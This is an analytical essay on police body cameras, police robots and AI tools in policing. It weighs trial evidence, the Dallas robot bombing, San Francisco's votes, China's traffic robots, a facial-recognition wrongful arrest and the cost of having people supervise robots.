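Police in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people, took part in the first randomised trial of police body cameras. In *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force*, Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland describe randomly assigning 988 shifts over a year from February 2012. On about half the shifts, officers wore cameras, recorded nearly every encounter and told people they were filming. Officers used force in eight incidents on the shifts with cameras and 17 on the shifts without.

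The effect looks large but rests on only 25 incidents. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two kinds of shift ran from 0.91 to 4.78, which includes 1, the ratio that would mean the cameras made no difference. One of the three authors was Rialto's police chief.

Use of force also fell on the shifts without cameras. Rialto's police had recorded 67 uses of force in the previous year, or about 33 for each half of the shifts, so the 17 on shifts without cameras were a drop of about half. The same 54 officers worked with and without cameras and may have carried better habits from one shift to the next, in which case the trial understates the cameras' effect. Or something else may have changed in the department that year. Complaints from the public fell from 24 to three, but they are just as hard to interpret, because two of the three concerned shifts with cameras.

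In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock reduced this problem by assigning cameras to officers instead of shifts. They assigned cameras to 1,189 officers in Washington DC and none to another 1,035, and followed both groups for at least seven months. Most officers complied. Those in the camera group uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. Yet the cameras had no detectable average effect on force or complaints. The best estimate was an extra 74 uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could easily be zero or a reduction.

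Yokum and colleagues checked whether something had hidden the cameras' effect. About a third of calls involved officers from both groups, so officers without cameras might have behaved better because colleagues were filming them. But neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. One more camera might also add little because people in Washington often film the police on their phones, but the cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer people are filming. Perhaps officers stop noticing the camera, and if so, they would probably get used to a robot too.

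These trials count uses of force from officers' own reports. An officer who knows there is a video may report a shove that she would otherwise have left out, and this extra reporting could hide a real reduction in force. Yokum and colleagues doubt that it did, because they find it implausible that cameras would greatly reduce the force officers usually leave out of reports while hardly changing the force they usually report.

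Results from other cities vary. In Phoenix, complaints fell but force rose, according to *Body-worn Cameras* in CrimeSolutions, a U.S. Justice Department collection of ratings. A 2020 review of many studies, *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, estimated that cameras reduced complaints by 16.6% and force by 6.8%, though the reduction in force could be due to chance. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 American studies of police reforms, ten of them about cameras. Force was 11% lower and complaints 18% lower with the reforms, but neither result was statistically significant.

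The reduction was clear only in two trials where officers had volunteered to wear cameras. Force and complaints combined were 31% lower in those trials, although the difference between volunteers and other officers could be due to chance. A department might get a similar result by giving robots to officers who want them, but the officers who most need watching are unlikely to volunteer.

Fewer complaints do not necessarily mean better conduct. Cain (2026) points out in *Do body cameras change police behaviour?* that cameras may instead discourage false or weak complaints.

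Cameras may also influence decisions other than whether to use force. Evidence for Justice's *Technology & Justice* describes a study of 697 American police agencies in which cameras were associated with fewer arrests of Black people, particularly for alcohol-related offences, where officers have a lot of discretion. There was no comparable reduction for more serious crimes. A robot witness might therefore influence an officer's decision to arrest a drunk man more than her decision to hit him, since she usually has longer to think about an arrest.

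### Who switches the camera on

*Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016) combined ten trials with 2,122 officers in eight police departments. On average the cameras had no effect on the use of force, but it went down in some places and up in others. The researchers suspected that the difference depended on how much choice officers had about recording, so they grouped the trials by how closely officers had followed the recording rules.

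In three trials, officers recorded encounters as instructed, and use of force was 37% lower on camera shifts than on shifts without cameras. In three others, officers kept cameras off on the no-camera shifts but chose when to record on the camera shifts, where use of force was 71% higher. In the remaining four, officers ignored the rules on both kinds of shift, and use of force did not differ between them.

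It is unclear why force would rise. An officer may switch the camera on when an encounter is already turning violent, and announcing it then may provoke the suspect further. Ariel and colleagues recommend that officers start recording early and tell people so at once. But the researchers randomised only the shifts, not officers' discretion. A department whose officers follow the recording rules may also supervise them better in other ways, and with only three or four trials in each group, one unusual department could greatly affect the results.

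Officers who can choose whether to record often do not. In a study of more than a million events in Milwaukee, Peterson and Lawrence (2024) found that officers activated their cameras on 41.5% of calls for service and in 44.1% of activities they started themselves. Cain reports that officers in the Australian state of Victoria failed to record nearly 18% of the incidents they were required to record.

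Some departments use a device that starts the camera when an officer draws a weapon, so the officer doesn't choose whether to record. Moreno (2026), in *Hands Off*, a student thesis at Princeton, estimates that the device reduced use of force by 36% to 44%, while ordinary cameras had no significant effect. The thesis compares departments that adopted the device at different times, so it cannot rule out the effects of any other changes they made when they adopted it.

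Officers in Washington did record, but force did not fall, which suggests that activation doesn't explain everything. In Rio de Janeiro, officers often refused to switch their cameras on, but *How body worn cameras affect the use of gunshots stop and searches* found that being assigned one still had a significant effect. Reliable recording probably helps, but these two cities suggest that it is neither sufficient nor always necessary.

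A robot could record its whole deployment, with no way for its human partner or operator to turn the recording off. Recording only after someone draws a weapon would be much less useful, because an officer can kneel on a man's neck with her gun in its holster. It would also miss the minutes before the weapon was drawn, which a court may need to see.

Continuous recording needs some exceptions, however. The ten trials let officers turn their cameras off when dealing with informants or serious sexual violence, and a robot that follows an officer into a home will sometimes film a child describing abuse. The officer could ask a supervisor outside the incident to pause the recording, and the robot could log the request. This would be slower than using a switch on her own camera, but it would prevent her from stopping the recording herself just before hitting someone.

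### Who keeps the footage and acts on it

Police usually control how body-camera footage is stored and who can access it. Cain describes an officer in New South Wales who destroyed two cameras after using excessive force, and four colleagues who knew and allegedly failed to report it. In 2023, the BBC reported more than 150 misuses of cameras in England and Wales, including lost and deleted footage. Live transmission from a robot to an outside body would prevent most of this.

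But even when footage survives, it may not affect the outcome of a complaint. Police in New South Wales cleared an officer of wrongdoing despite body-camera and police-station video that appeared to show officers assaulting a man named Brad Kellson. They did so even though a magistrate had found that some of the officers had deliberately colluded. Cain concludes that civilians should control the complaints system, as the police ombudsman does in Northern Ireland.

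Organisations closer to American police want outside rules as well. R Street's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (2025) recommends statewide rules on activating cameras, sharing evidence and releasing footage to the public. The National Policing Institute considers cameras most effective when they supplement a strong existing system of accountability.

The reason is easier to see if recording is treated as the first step in a chain:

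chance of consequences = chance of recording × chance the video survives × chance an independent person watches it × chance that person acts

Suppose an officer uses unlawful force, and she faces consequences only if the force is recorded, someone reviews the recording, and two further steps succeed. The chance of a recording is 40%, close to the rate in Milwaukee. The other chances are invented, with 10% for the review and 95% and 50% for the further steps. She then has about a 2% chance of facing consequences. If she has a robot partner that always records, this rises to about 5%. If an outside reviewer also watches every use of force, it rises to 48%.

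This may help explain the result in Washington. If officers there expected nobody to watch most of the videos, a camera gave them little reason to change. Jefferys and colleagues also suggest that officers in the two early trials with volunteers may have expected closer scrutiny than their supervisors could provide. Companies now sell software that processes camera footage automatically, which could help reviewers choose what to watch. But the software would have to find cases that officers had not reported, since reviewers can easily find the reported ones.

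A department could test whether review matters more than recording. Washington, D.C., built its trial into the rollout of its cameras, so the trial cost little extra. A city introducing robots could do the same by giving every robot a camera and telling a randomly chosen half of the officers that an outside body would watch the footage of every use of force.

### Whether a second officer helps

In the 1970s, researchers in San Diego compared patrol cars carrying one officer with cars carrying two. *Patrol Staffing in San Diego* (Boydstun, Sherry and Moelter, 1977) reported that officers in two-officer cars drew more complaints from the public and met more resistance to arrest. If partners restrained each other, the two-officer cars should have had less of both.

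An officer working alone may talk for longer or wait for help, while two officers may feel confident enough to grab someone straight away. The study is old and was mainly about safety and efficiency, so it offers little evidence about why the complaints differed. But it gives reason to doubt that a partner automatically makes an officer gentler. A robot could embolden her in the same way, particularly if it can shield her from bullets.

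Partners can also teach each other bad habits. Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart, in *Causal peer effects in police misconduct* (2019), used records of about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police. They looked at people who changed line managers and so got new colleagues, which helps separate the influence of colleagues from the tendency of similar people to work together. A 10% increase in the colleagues' past misconduct raised a person's later misconduct by about 8%.

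*Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force* (Ouellet and colleagues, 2019) used complaints to map connections among 8,642 Chicago officers. Officers were more likely to face complaints of excessive force if more of the colleagues named alongside them had a history of such complaints. This is weaker evidence of influence than the London study, because officers who work in the same violent district may attract similar complaints without influencing each other. *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?* (Simpson and Kirk, 2022) looked for the same pattern in Dallas and did not find it.

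A robot might learn misconduct from data, though not out of loyalty or a wish to fit in. If engineers trained its software on past arrests, and officers had recorded handcuffed men as "resisting" to justify hitting them, the robot could learn to classify people as resisting when they were not. It might then confirm its partner's false account. A new officer paired with a robot instead of a human would also lose a colleague who might teach her to cover up misconduct, but who might also show her how to calm a frightened man.

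### The officers beside Derek Chauvin

On 25 May 2020, Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for more than nine minutes. Three other officers were there. J. Alexander Kueng and Thomas Lane helped hold Floyd down, and Tou Thao kept back bystanders who were begging the police to stop. The department already had a policy requiring officers to intervene when a colleague used excessive force.

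Lane asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side. Chauvin refused, and Lane did not insist. Kueng checked for a pulse and told the others he couldn't find one, but Chauvin stayed where he was. Kueng and Lane had been full officers for only a few days, while Chauvin had 19 years' experience and had helped train Kueng. Lane seems to have understood the danger well enough to raise it, but he left the decision to Chauvin.

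In February 2022, a federal jury convicted all three officers of violating Floyd's rights by failing to give him medical care. It also convicted Thao and Kueng of failing to stop Chauvin's unreasonable force, a charge Lane did not face. Their federal sentences ranged from two and a half to three and a half years. In state court, Lane and Kueng later pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting manslaughter, and a judge convicted Thao of the same crime.

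Body cameras did not prevent Floyd's death either. The officers were wearing them, although Chauvin's fell off in the struggle. The police department's first public statement described a "medical incident" and did not mention the knee on Floyd's neck. A teenager's phone video contradicted it within hours. The department had its own footage, but the truth came out so quickly because of a recording the police did not control.

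A 911 dispatcher was in much the same position as a robot's remote operator. She was watching live video from a street camera and saw the officers on top of Floyd for so long that she wondered whether the picture had frozen. She phoned a sergeant to report it and told him he could call her a snitch. But she had no authority over Chauvin and no way to speak as an equal to the others who might have rescued Floyd. An operator with a loudspeaker and a higher rank than the officers at the scene might have done better.

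Some departments now train officers to intervene. New Orleans began one such programme, EPIC (Ethical Policing Is Courageous), in 2016. Georgetown University's law school has since spread a similar one, ABLE, to departments across the United States. The training presents intervening as loyalty, because it can save a colleague's career as well as a suspect's life. Officers practise what to say and how to take over from a colleague who is losing control.

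Peer intervention training addresses Lane's problem more directly than another rule would, but there is little evidence that it reduces force. *The Impact of Active Bystandership Training on Officer Confidence and Ability to Address Ethical Challenges* (Taniguchi and colleagues, 2022) evaluated such training, but an officer who feels confident in a classroom may still give way to a senior colleague on the street. Jefferys and colleagues included five studies of police training in their review, none of them about peer intervention. They also found that studies of some other popular kinds of training measured attitudes more often than behaviour.

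The training could still be useful on joint patrols. If officers agreed beforehand that a robot's warning was a prompt to change places, not an accusation, they might resent it less. They would need to practise with the robot, since a siren could startle an officer into tightening her grip.

### What carries over to a robot

A robot in Lane's place would have had no career to protect and no reason to defer to Chauvin. Ariel and colleagues quote the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who observed that inquiries into police corruption on several continents have found a code of silence. They argue that recording makes this "curtain of silence" easier to lift. Arkin proposed robots that would report misconduct by soldiers. A police robot that did the same would not have to betray a friend.

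A robot could also record an arrest better than a body camera. A camera on an officer's chest points away from her, so it may show a suspect's face but miss her knee or fist. A robot a few steps away can film both people and the distance between them. It could also announce how long a suspect had been face down and alert a supervisor after the first minute. Derek Chauvin ignored his colleagues and bystanders while he knelt on George Floyd's neck, so he would probably have ignored a robot too, but a supervisor watching its live video could have ordered him to get up.

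However, the department can suppress a robot's reports without threats or bribes. It can raise the threshold at which the software flags force, delay repairing a camera or move the robot to a district where officers rarely use force. Each decision could have an ordinary explanation, such as a tight budget or too many false alarms. To prevent the department from controlling how much misconduct its robots find, an outside body would have to approve changes to the reporting software and see the records of repairs and transfers.

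The human partner can also learn to keep the robot from recording her misconduct. She could send it to guard the back door before she hits someone, or block its view with her body. If its microphone is poor, she might make threats quietly. A single gap in the video doesn't prove misconduct, because she may have had a good reason to send the robot away. But if the robot is absent from most incidents where she uses force and usually beside her at other times, an investigator should ask why.

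Even a robot that films everything does not record it neutrally. *Producing and interpreting body-worn video* (2026) argues that decisions about what to record, what to select and how to design the system shape footage in ways viewers often cannot see. Asaro (2016), in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to Robocop?*, gives an older example from the film industry, which designed colour film to show detail in pale faces at the expense of dark ones. A robot with a similar fault might provide less clear evidence when an officer hits a Black man than when she hits a white man.

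Asaro warns that body cameras, or even a robot police officer, could "further obscure accountability by adding new layers of opacity". He notes that police cameras filmed several high-profile killings in which the officers faced no charges or convictions. With a robot that reports misconduct, people may also treat the absence of a report as evidence that nothing happened. If an officer breaks a man's wrist while the robot is facing the other way, the department can tell him that an impartial machine was present and reported nothing. He may then be less likely to win his complaint than if the officer had been alone.

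## What deployed police robots show

The robots that police have used so far are much simpler than the partners Sinclair and English imagined, and few have carried weapons. For each one, it matters who decided what the machine did, who could have stopped it, what it recorded and who reviewed the recording.

### Dallas

At 8:57 p.m. on 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army veteran, began shooting at police near the end of a peaceful protest in Dallas, and he killed five officers. According to Police1's *Timeline*, officers followed a trail of his blood through El Centro College and cornered him in a hallway, where a standoff began at about 9:15 p.m. He and the police exchanged more than 200 rounds.

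Larry Gordon, a police negotiator, talked to Johnson for about four hours from roughly 30 feet away. Johnson refused to surrender and falsely claimed to have planted explosives around the city centre. Commanders considered waiting him out, approaching from above and using specialised weapons, but judged each option too dangerous. At about 1:28 a.m. they sent a bomb-disposal robot down the hallway with a pound of C-4 explosive and killed him.

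Police chief David Brown authorised the killing, and Senior Corporal Jeremy Borchardt drove the robot by remote control. Scherer (2016) argues in *Op-ed* that detonating the bomb was legally no different from a sniper pulling a trigger.

Several people could have stopped the plan, but nearly all of them worked for a department that had just lost four officers. A fifth officer who was killed worked for the city's transit agency. According to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), Brown said the plan "wasn't an ethical dilemma for me" and that his officers had improvised it in 15 or 20 minutes. He asked how much explosive they were using, and his only guidance was not to bring down the building, where two students were hiding at the time.

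Gordon was the officer closest to Johnson, but he could not act as an independent check. In Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, he recalls a colleague holding a phone up to his face as news arrived that one officer after another had died. In the last minutes, he had to keep Johnson talking so that Johnson would not notice the robot's humming. Gordon still thinks the decision was right.

The police collected plenty of evidence, but people outside law enforcement could see little of it. The department investigated its own officers for a year. It reviewed more than 500 video files and interviewed more than 240 people, according to the Dallas Observer. The district attorney then took the case to a grand jury, as happens with every police shooting there. In early 2018 the grand jury declined to charge anyone, and prosecutors returned all the evidence to the police.

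News organisations had asked for the surveillance video, ballistic reports and negotiation transcripts, but officials refused because the investigation was still open, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. Body-camera footage came out only in 2021, after a records request. The grand jury only had to decide whether to charge someone with a crime, not whether a police chief should be able to approve within 20 minutes a new way of killing people.

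### Whether the robot could have spared Johnson

Because of the robot, officers didn't have to walk into Johnson's line of fire. It had cost $151,000 in 2008, and Brown said it still worked after the explosion. Critics think police with such a robot should have been able to spare Johnson too.

Jackson's *I Approved It…And I'll Do It Again* argues that Johnson was less dangerous once the police had wounded and trapped him, and that the robot could have carried stun grenades or tear gas. Peter Asaro also asked why police had not used tear gas, in remarks republished by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Johnson was in a hallway with officers about 30 feet away, and investigators later collected 118 shell casings from it. An opinion article on Common Dreams (2016) wrongly places him in a garage and calls the killing unlawful because he was apparently isolated there and threatened nobody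 immediately.

Duke University's *Why didn’t the Dallas police use nonlethals against Micah Johnson?* (2016) defends the police. It argues that Johnson might have brought a gas mask, and that tear gas doesn't reliably incapacitate people, so he might still have been able to press a button to set off any bombs he had planted. The article also argues that police had too little time to fit a Taser to the robot and be confident of aiming it. If the attempt had failed, Johnson would have known to shoot at the robot.

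The point about the button is strong, since the police could not know that he was lying. The point about time is weaker, because officers negotiated for four hours and needed only 20 minutes to improvise a bomb. They could probably have attached a gas canister if someone had thought of it early enough. Their first attempt to set off the bomb, with a detonating cord, failed too, so they used a backup.

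Gas can also be deadly. Jackson's list of alternatives includes the sedative gas that Russian forces used to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, but the gas killed about 130 people. PBS NewsHour reported that police in Tennessee used a robot in 2011 to fire tear gas into a suspect's mobile home. The home caught fire and burned down, but the suspect escaped unharmed.

The robot was expendable but the officers in the hallway were not, so the matter depends on whether they could have withdrawn and sealed off the hallway without giving him a chance to escape or shoot someone else. The police thought they couldn't, and they may have been right, but the secrecy made it hard for anyone else to test their judgement.

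*Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment* (Wanebo, 2018) proposes a stricter legal test for deadly force when officers have time to think. Courts would consider how long the officers had, whether they could have used a nonlethal alternative and had considered doing so, and whether the situation was static or changing. They would also consider whether the suspect posed an imminent threat or was merely in a position to pose one. Wanebo concludes that the police in Dallas acted recklessly but still reasonably.

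If Dallas passes even this test, the test would not restrain police much in extreme cases, though it could matter more in ordinary ones. Scherer also thinks the killing was justified, but like Kristian he worries that police will start using armed robots in less exceptional situations. In February 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Dallas was still the only known case of American police killing someone with a robot.

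### San Francisco's two votes

Dallas police approved their plan in private and within minutes. San Francisco debated the same idea in public because a new California law required police to list certain equipment, such as grenades and armoured vehicles, and get explicit approval to use it.

In November 2022, eight of the city's eleven supervisors voted to let police use robots for deadly force in extreme circumstances. The police said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but wanted to be able to attach explosives. The supervisors had amended the policy to let only a few senior officers authorise a killing, so everyone with the power to stop the robot would have worked for the police, as in Dallas.

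After protests, five supervisors changed sides at the second vote in December, and the board voted 8–3 to ban lethal robots, according to ACLU of Northern California's *Lessons from San Francisco’s Killer Robot Debate* (2022). Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022) reported that the supervisors also sent the issue back to a committee and could still allow lethal robots later. In nearby Oakland, police had wanted to arm robots with shotguns but settled for pepper spray after public opposition.

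The second vote stopped a weapon before anyone had used it, whereas a human partner usually has to intervene during an emergency. But the outcome depended on public attention. Officials who still supported the robots complained, with some justification, that nothing substantive had changed between the votes. The technology and the proposal were the same, but more people were objecting. A software update that lowers the threshold for firing a Taser might not attract protesters the way a killer robot does.

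San Francisco still let police send robots to look around dangerous places so that officers could stay back. Even this use may disturb evidence that the robot is supposed to preserve. Lartey (2022), in *What San Francisco’s Killer Robots Debate Tells Us About Policing*, describes a Florida murder case in which police and prosecutors said that a police robot might have moved a shell casing at the alleged crime scene. The robot's video could show whether it moved the casing, if the camera was pointing at the floor and the police kept the recording.

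### New York's subway robot

New York's police have twice given up on an unarmed robot. They leased a robot dog in December 2020, used it in several incidents, including a hostage situation in the Bronx, and returned it in April 2021 after months of criticism. In October 2023 they began a trial of the K5, a wheeled security robot, in the Times Square subway station. Thomas writes in *Are Police Robots the Future of Law Enforcement?* that it patrolled and recorded overnight and had a button people could press to alert the police. The police stopped using it a few months later.

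Officers reportedly had to accompany the K5, so the trial was a joint patrol, but it tested very little of whether a robot and an officer can keep each other accountable. The K5 could not use force, so the officer had no dangerous decision to interrupt. An officer who steers a robot away from a staircase or protects it from vandals is only looking after it. The cost of the officer's time is a separate problem.

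If the K5's escort had shoved someone in the station at 3 a.m., the robot's cameras might have recorded it. But the recording would have belonged to the police department, and the robot's button also connected people to the police. Someone who wanted to complain about the officer next to the robot would have needed a button that connected them to someone other than the police.

### Traffic duty and joint patrols in China

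China's police robots are newer, and there are more of them. Hangzhou's fifteen robots began work on 1 May 2026 around West Lake, a popular tourist area. Each is 1.88 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms. They spot e-bike riders without helmets, cars stopping over marked lines and pedestrians crossing against the signals, and they give spoken warnings.

The robots decide when to warn someone, but not whether to punish anyone. Popa explains that when a robot detects a violation, it records it and sends the file to the traffic police bureau, where a human decides what to do. Chinese law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. Police teams can also monitor and dispatch the robots through a central platform.

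This is a real check on the robot. The human at the bureau can look at the file for a minute or an hour, time that the officer in the hallway doesn't have. If the robot has mistaken a grey hat for bare hair, the rider is told off unnecessarily, but the human can stop the mistake from going any further. The arrangement works only because nothing urgent depends on the human's decision.

Most of what is known about the robots' performance comes from their maker, SUPCON Information. The company claims that they have issued more than 170,000 warnings and helped cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and of cars crossing stop lines by more than 40%. The news agency Reuters, whose report AsiaOne published as *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), could not verify the figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its request for comment.

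The number of warnings is plausible, at about 100 a day for each robot. The 40% figure is harder to assess without knowing what happened at similar junctions that had no robots. Extra human officers or the novelty of the machines could also have made people more careful. SUPCON acknowledges that strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors, so if the robots themselves counted the violations, a wet August could have lowered the count without any change in how people behaved.

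The company also says that its robots recognise violations with more than 95% accuracy. If this means that 95% of warnings are correct, about 8,500 of the 170,000 went to people who had done nothing wrong. If it means that the robots classify 95% of all road users correctly, the number of mistaken warnings could be much higher, because most people at a junction are probably obeying the rules.

Even the robots' working hours are uncertain. A SUPCON manager said they operate from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., or eleven hours, while Popa reports eight or nine hours a day. The robots may spend the difference charging. An independent evaluation could easily settle this, and could also check a sample of warnings against the video and publish how many people complained.

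Police elsewhere in China are using similar machines. Wuhu, in Anhui province, has tried humanoid traffic robots that direct vehicles with gestures and give voice warnings. SUPCON says nearly 50 of its own robots are working in about eight cities, and it expects the number to approach 200 by the end of 2026.

The patrols in Bantian, an area of Shenzhen, are closer to Sinclair's joint patrol. NDTV Profit reports that humanoid robots there have joined officers on foot patrols in shopping areas, where they watch public spaces, collect video and help with routine tasks. Bantian has also opened a robotic police station with drones, robot dogs and self-driving patrol cars. The authorities say the robots are meant to assist officers, not replace them, and to free them for more important cases.

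Some of the larger claims about Bantian, such as that its robots can detect suspicious behaviour, come from social media posts. Videos show robots walking beside officers, but not how often the robots flag an innocent person or what an officer does when that happens. A useful test would compare the robots' alerts with what officers found when they followed them up, and would also include the alerts that officers ignored.

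The Bantian robots may well film the officers they work with, but none of their reported tasks involves monitoring those officers. One of the humanoids is 1.38 metres tall and weighs about 40 kilograms, so it would struggle to restrain an adult even if it were programmed to. Commercial pressures may also make it harder to use robots to hold officers accountable. Zhang Guibing, an executive at the Chinese robotics company AiMOGA, expects that police robots sold abroad would have to fit into local police computer systems. Their recordings would then normally go to the police first, unless the buyer arranged otherwise.

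### Singapore's plans

Singapore wants AI-driven humanoid robots to help with dangerous police work and prison duties by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura bakal punya polisi robot humanoid AI 2028 nanti* (2026). This is a target, not yet evidence of what the robots can do.

Prisons would be a hard place to test whether robots and officers can keep each other accountable. On a street, a bystander can film an officer, as a teenager did when Derek Chauvin killed George Floyd. In a cell, the only witnesses may be other prisoners, whom investigators may not believe. A robot could therefore make a bigger difference there than on patrol, but only if somebody outside the prison received its video.

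### A face match that nobody checked

None of these deployments tested a robot that could restrain or report its human partner. They also show little about how well officers check a machine when the stakes are high, because people still made the serious decisions with most of the robots. However, police have used other software to make serious decisions, and in one recent case they had far more time to check it than an officer beside an armed robot would have.

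On 14 July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Facial recognition software had linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail, then stayed in jail in North Dakota until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She left jail in the North Dakota winter with only the summer clothes she was arrested in.

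Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review, uses the case to argue that AI can help police avoid accountability. The police admitted to "a few errors", including relying on a partner agency's use of AI, and changed their policy, but they did not apologise to Lipps. The software's manufacturer said that trained professionals must independently corroborate a match. The police could therefore blame the software, while its manufacturer could blame them. In a moral crumple zone the officer would take the blame, but here no individual seems to have done so.

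Vagle blames automation bias. He also thinks the software's secrecy and complexity keep police from finding out why it was wrong, which makes it easier for them to deflect blame.

Automation bias fits the case better. An officer could have discovered that the algorithm had matched the wrong woman without understanding how it worked, by phoning her or asking where she had been on the day of the fraud. The secrecy matters more for preventing the next mistake, since engineers who cannot examine a bad match cannot easily correct its cause. It is unclear how much the police checked before they obtained the warrant, so they may have looked for corroboration and done it badly.

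The case suggests that more time may not be enough to make human partners reliable. The officer in the hallway might have 0.8 seconds to stop a robot, but the people handling Lipps's case had more than five months after her arrest, and several of them could have asked for evidence besides the match. Each may have assumed that somebody else already had. Time helps only if a specific person is required to use it, for example by writing down what evidence besides the match connects the suspect to the crime. Except in emergencies, a department could require the same of an officer who approves a robot's decision to follow or search someone.

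There have been other cases like Lipps's. Vagle cites an American Civil Liberties Union list of more than a dozen wrongful arrests after police relied on facial recognition. The list cannot show how often officers catch a bad match, because a match that an officer correctly rejects leads to no arrest or lawsuit. To measure that, departments would have to record every match and what the officer did with it.

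### Police reports that software drafts

Some police departments also use AI to draft officers' reports, often from body camera audio. The officer then corrects and signs the draft. The companies that sell AI to police advise that a human should always oversee it, but Vagle expects officers to defer to it out of habit. The benefit may also be small, since a 2024 study he cites found that AI did not help officers write reports faster.

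Software that drafts police reports comes closer than any of the robots to producing its own account of what an officer did. Suppose an officer hits a man who is already in handcuffs. A microphone picks up the click of the handcuffs, then the man shouting that he isn't resisting. The software's draft puts these events in that order. The officer changes the draft to say that he attacked her before she handcuffed him. If the department keeps only the version she signed, nobody can see what she changed.

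California's Senate Bill 524, passed in 2025, requires police to disclose when they have used AI to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the report. The officer must also sign to confirm that the facts are true. An investigator can therefore compare the draft with the final report and ask the officer to explain any differences.

Keeping the draft also helps when the software is at fault. If the software writes that the man said "I'll kill you" when he said "you'll kill me", the draft shows where the mistake came from. The officer is still responsible for signing the report, and rightly so if she remembers what he said. But she may not remember, and reading the draft first may replace her memory with the software's version. A department could avoid this by having officers write a few sentences from memory before they see the draft.

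A changed draft does not prove that an officer lied. Officers are supposed to correct the software's mistakes, since body-camera microphones miss things and the software misunderstands people. Somebody has to listen to the recording to tell a correction from a lie. A defence lawyer has a good reason to do that if prosecutors charge the man. If they don't charge him, the draft may stay unread on the department's server.

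## Why the human partner may be withdrawn

Police departments are interested in robots largely because they don't have enough officers. In *Humanoids in uniform*, Singh, a police lieutenant, cites surveys in which 87% of American law enforcement agencies were not fully staffed and 65% had cut services or specialised units for lack of staff. Singh suggests that humanoid robots could take minor reports and direct traffic. But if every robot needs a permanent human partner, the department has to buy the robot and still pay the officer.

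Sinclair lists extra capacity as the first benefit of police robots. He says a remotely operated robot frees up no officers, because it only moves an officer from the street to the controls. He expects a real gain in capacity when a fully autonomous robot replaces an officer, or two officers where police patrol in pairs. He cites a Pentagon report which concluded that a dedicated operator for each robot "will not pass the common sense test". Yet his rule would put an officer beside every patrol robot, which gives up much of the gain.

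### What a pair costs

Private security guards in the United States earn about $40,000 a year, roughly half as much as police officers, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short Circuiting*. An officer who earns $80,000 for 2,080 hours of work costs about $38 an hour, before pensions, insurance and equipment.

Robots are much cheaper than human officers. Knightscope's *MaaS Subscription Price* advertises the company's security robots at about $0.75 to $9 an hour. Police in Huntington Park, California, paid $8,000 a month for a Knightscope K5, according to MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. That comes to $11 an hour if the robot works day and night. The table uses the Huntington Park price for the robot and includes only pay for the human officers.

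| Who is working | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| One officer | $38 |
| Two officers | $77 |
| A robot alone, day and night | $11 |
| A robot and a human partner, day and night | $49 |
| A robot and a human partner, one eight-hour shift a day | $71 |
| A robot, a human partner and a remote operator | $88 |
| A robot that shares one remote supervisor with nine others | $15 |

Pairing a robot permanently with one officer is expensive because the department pays for the robot all month but uses it only during that officer's eight-hour shifts. This wastes one of the robot's main advantages, which is that it doesn't need to sleep.

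These figures probably understate the cost of officers. Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, a student project page that argues for Knightscope's robots, puts the cost of hiring an officer at up to $150 an hour. The figures also understate the cost of the robots in Sinclair's proposal, since a K5 can't restrain anyone and does much less than an officer.

A department that already sends out officers in pairs can still save money by replacing one of them with a robot, which would cut the pair's cost from $77 to $49 an hour. But the department could save far more by removing the other officer too. With 20 robots on patrol day and night, human partners would cost about $6.7 million a year in pay, while two remote supervisors on duty at all times would cost about $0.7 million.

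### From partner to supervisor

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out". Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate it from how long a robot can work acceptably by itself and how long a person then needs to put it back on track:

machines per person = (time a robot can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

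Suppose a patrol robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes, the supervisor can help nine others, so she can manage ten robots.

Ten is an upper limit, and it applies only to identical robots that work independently. Crandall and colleagues point out that people also need time to work out what a robot has been doing before they can help it. If this takes half a minute, each intervention lasts a minute and a half and the estimate falls to seven. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report a more accurate model than the usual ones, which are based on how long a robot can be left alone.

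The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time. If each of ten robots needs help a tenth of the time, at random, two or more will need it at once about 26% of the time. With four robots this falls to 5%. The second robot can wait a minute on a quiet night, but not if it is about to shock someone.

A robot that might use force at any moment can't safely be left alone at all. The numerator is then zero, and the formula gives one robot per person. So the same robot might need a tenth of a supervisor's time while it patrols an empty car park and all of it when it meets a man with a knife. A department that bases its staffing on quiet patrols will have too few supervisors when several robots meet trouble at once.

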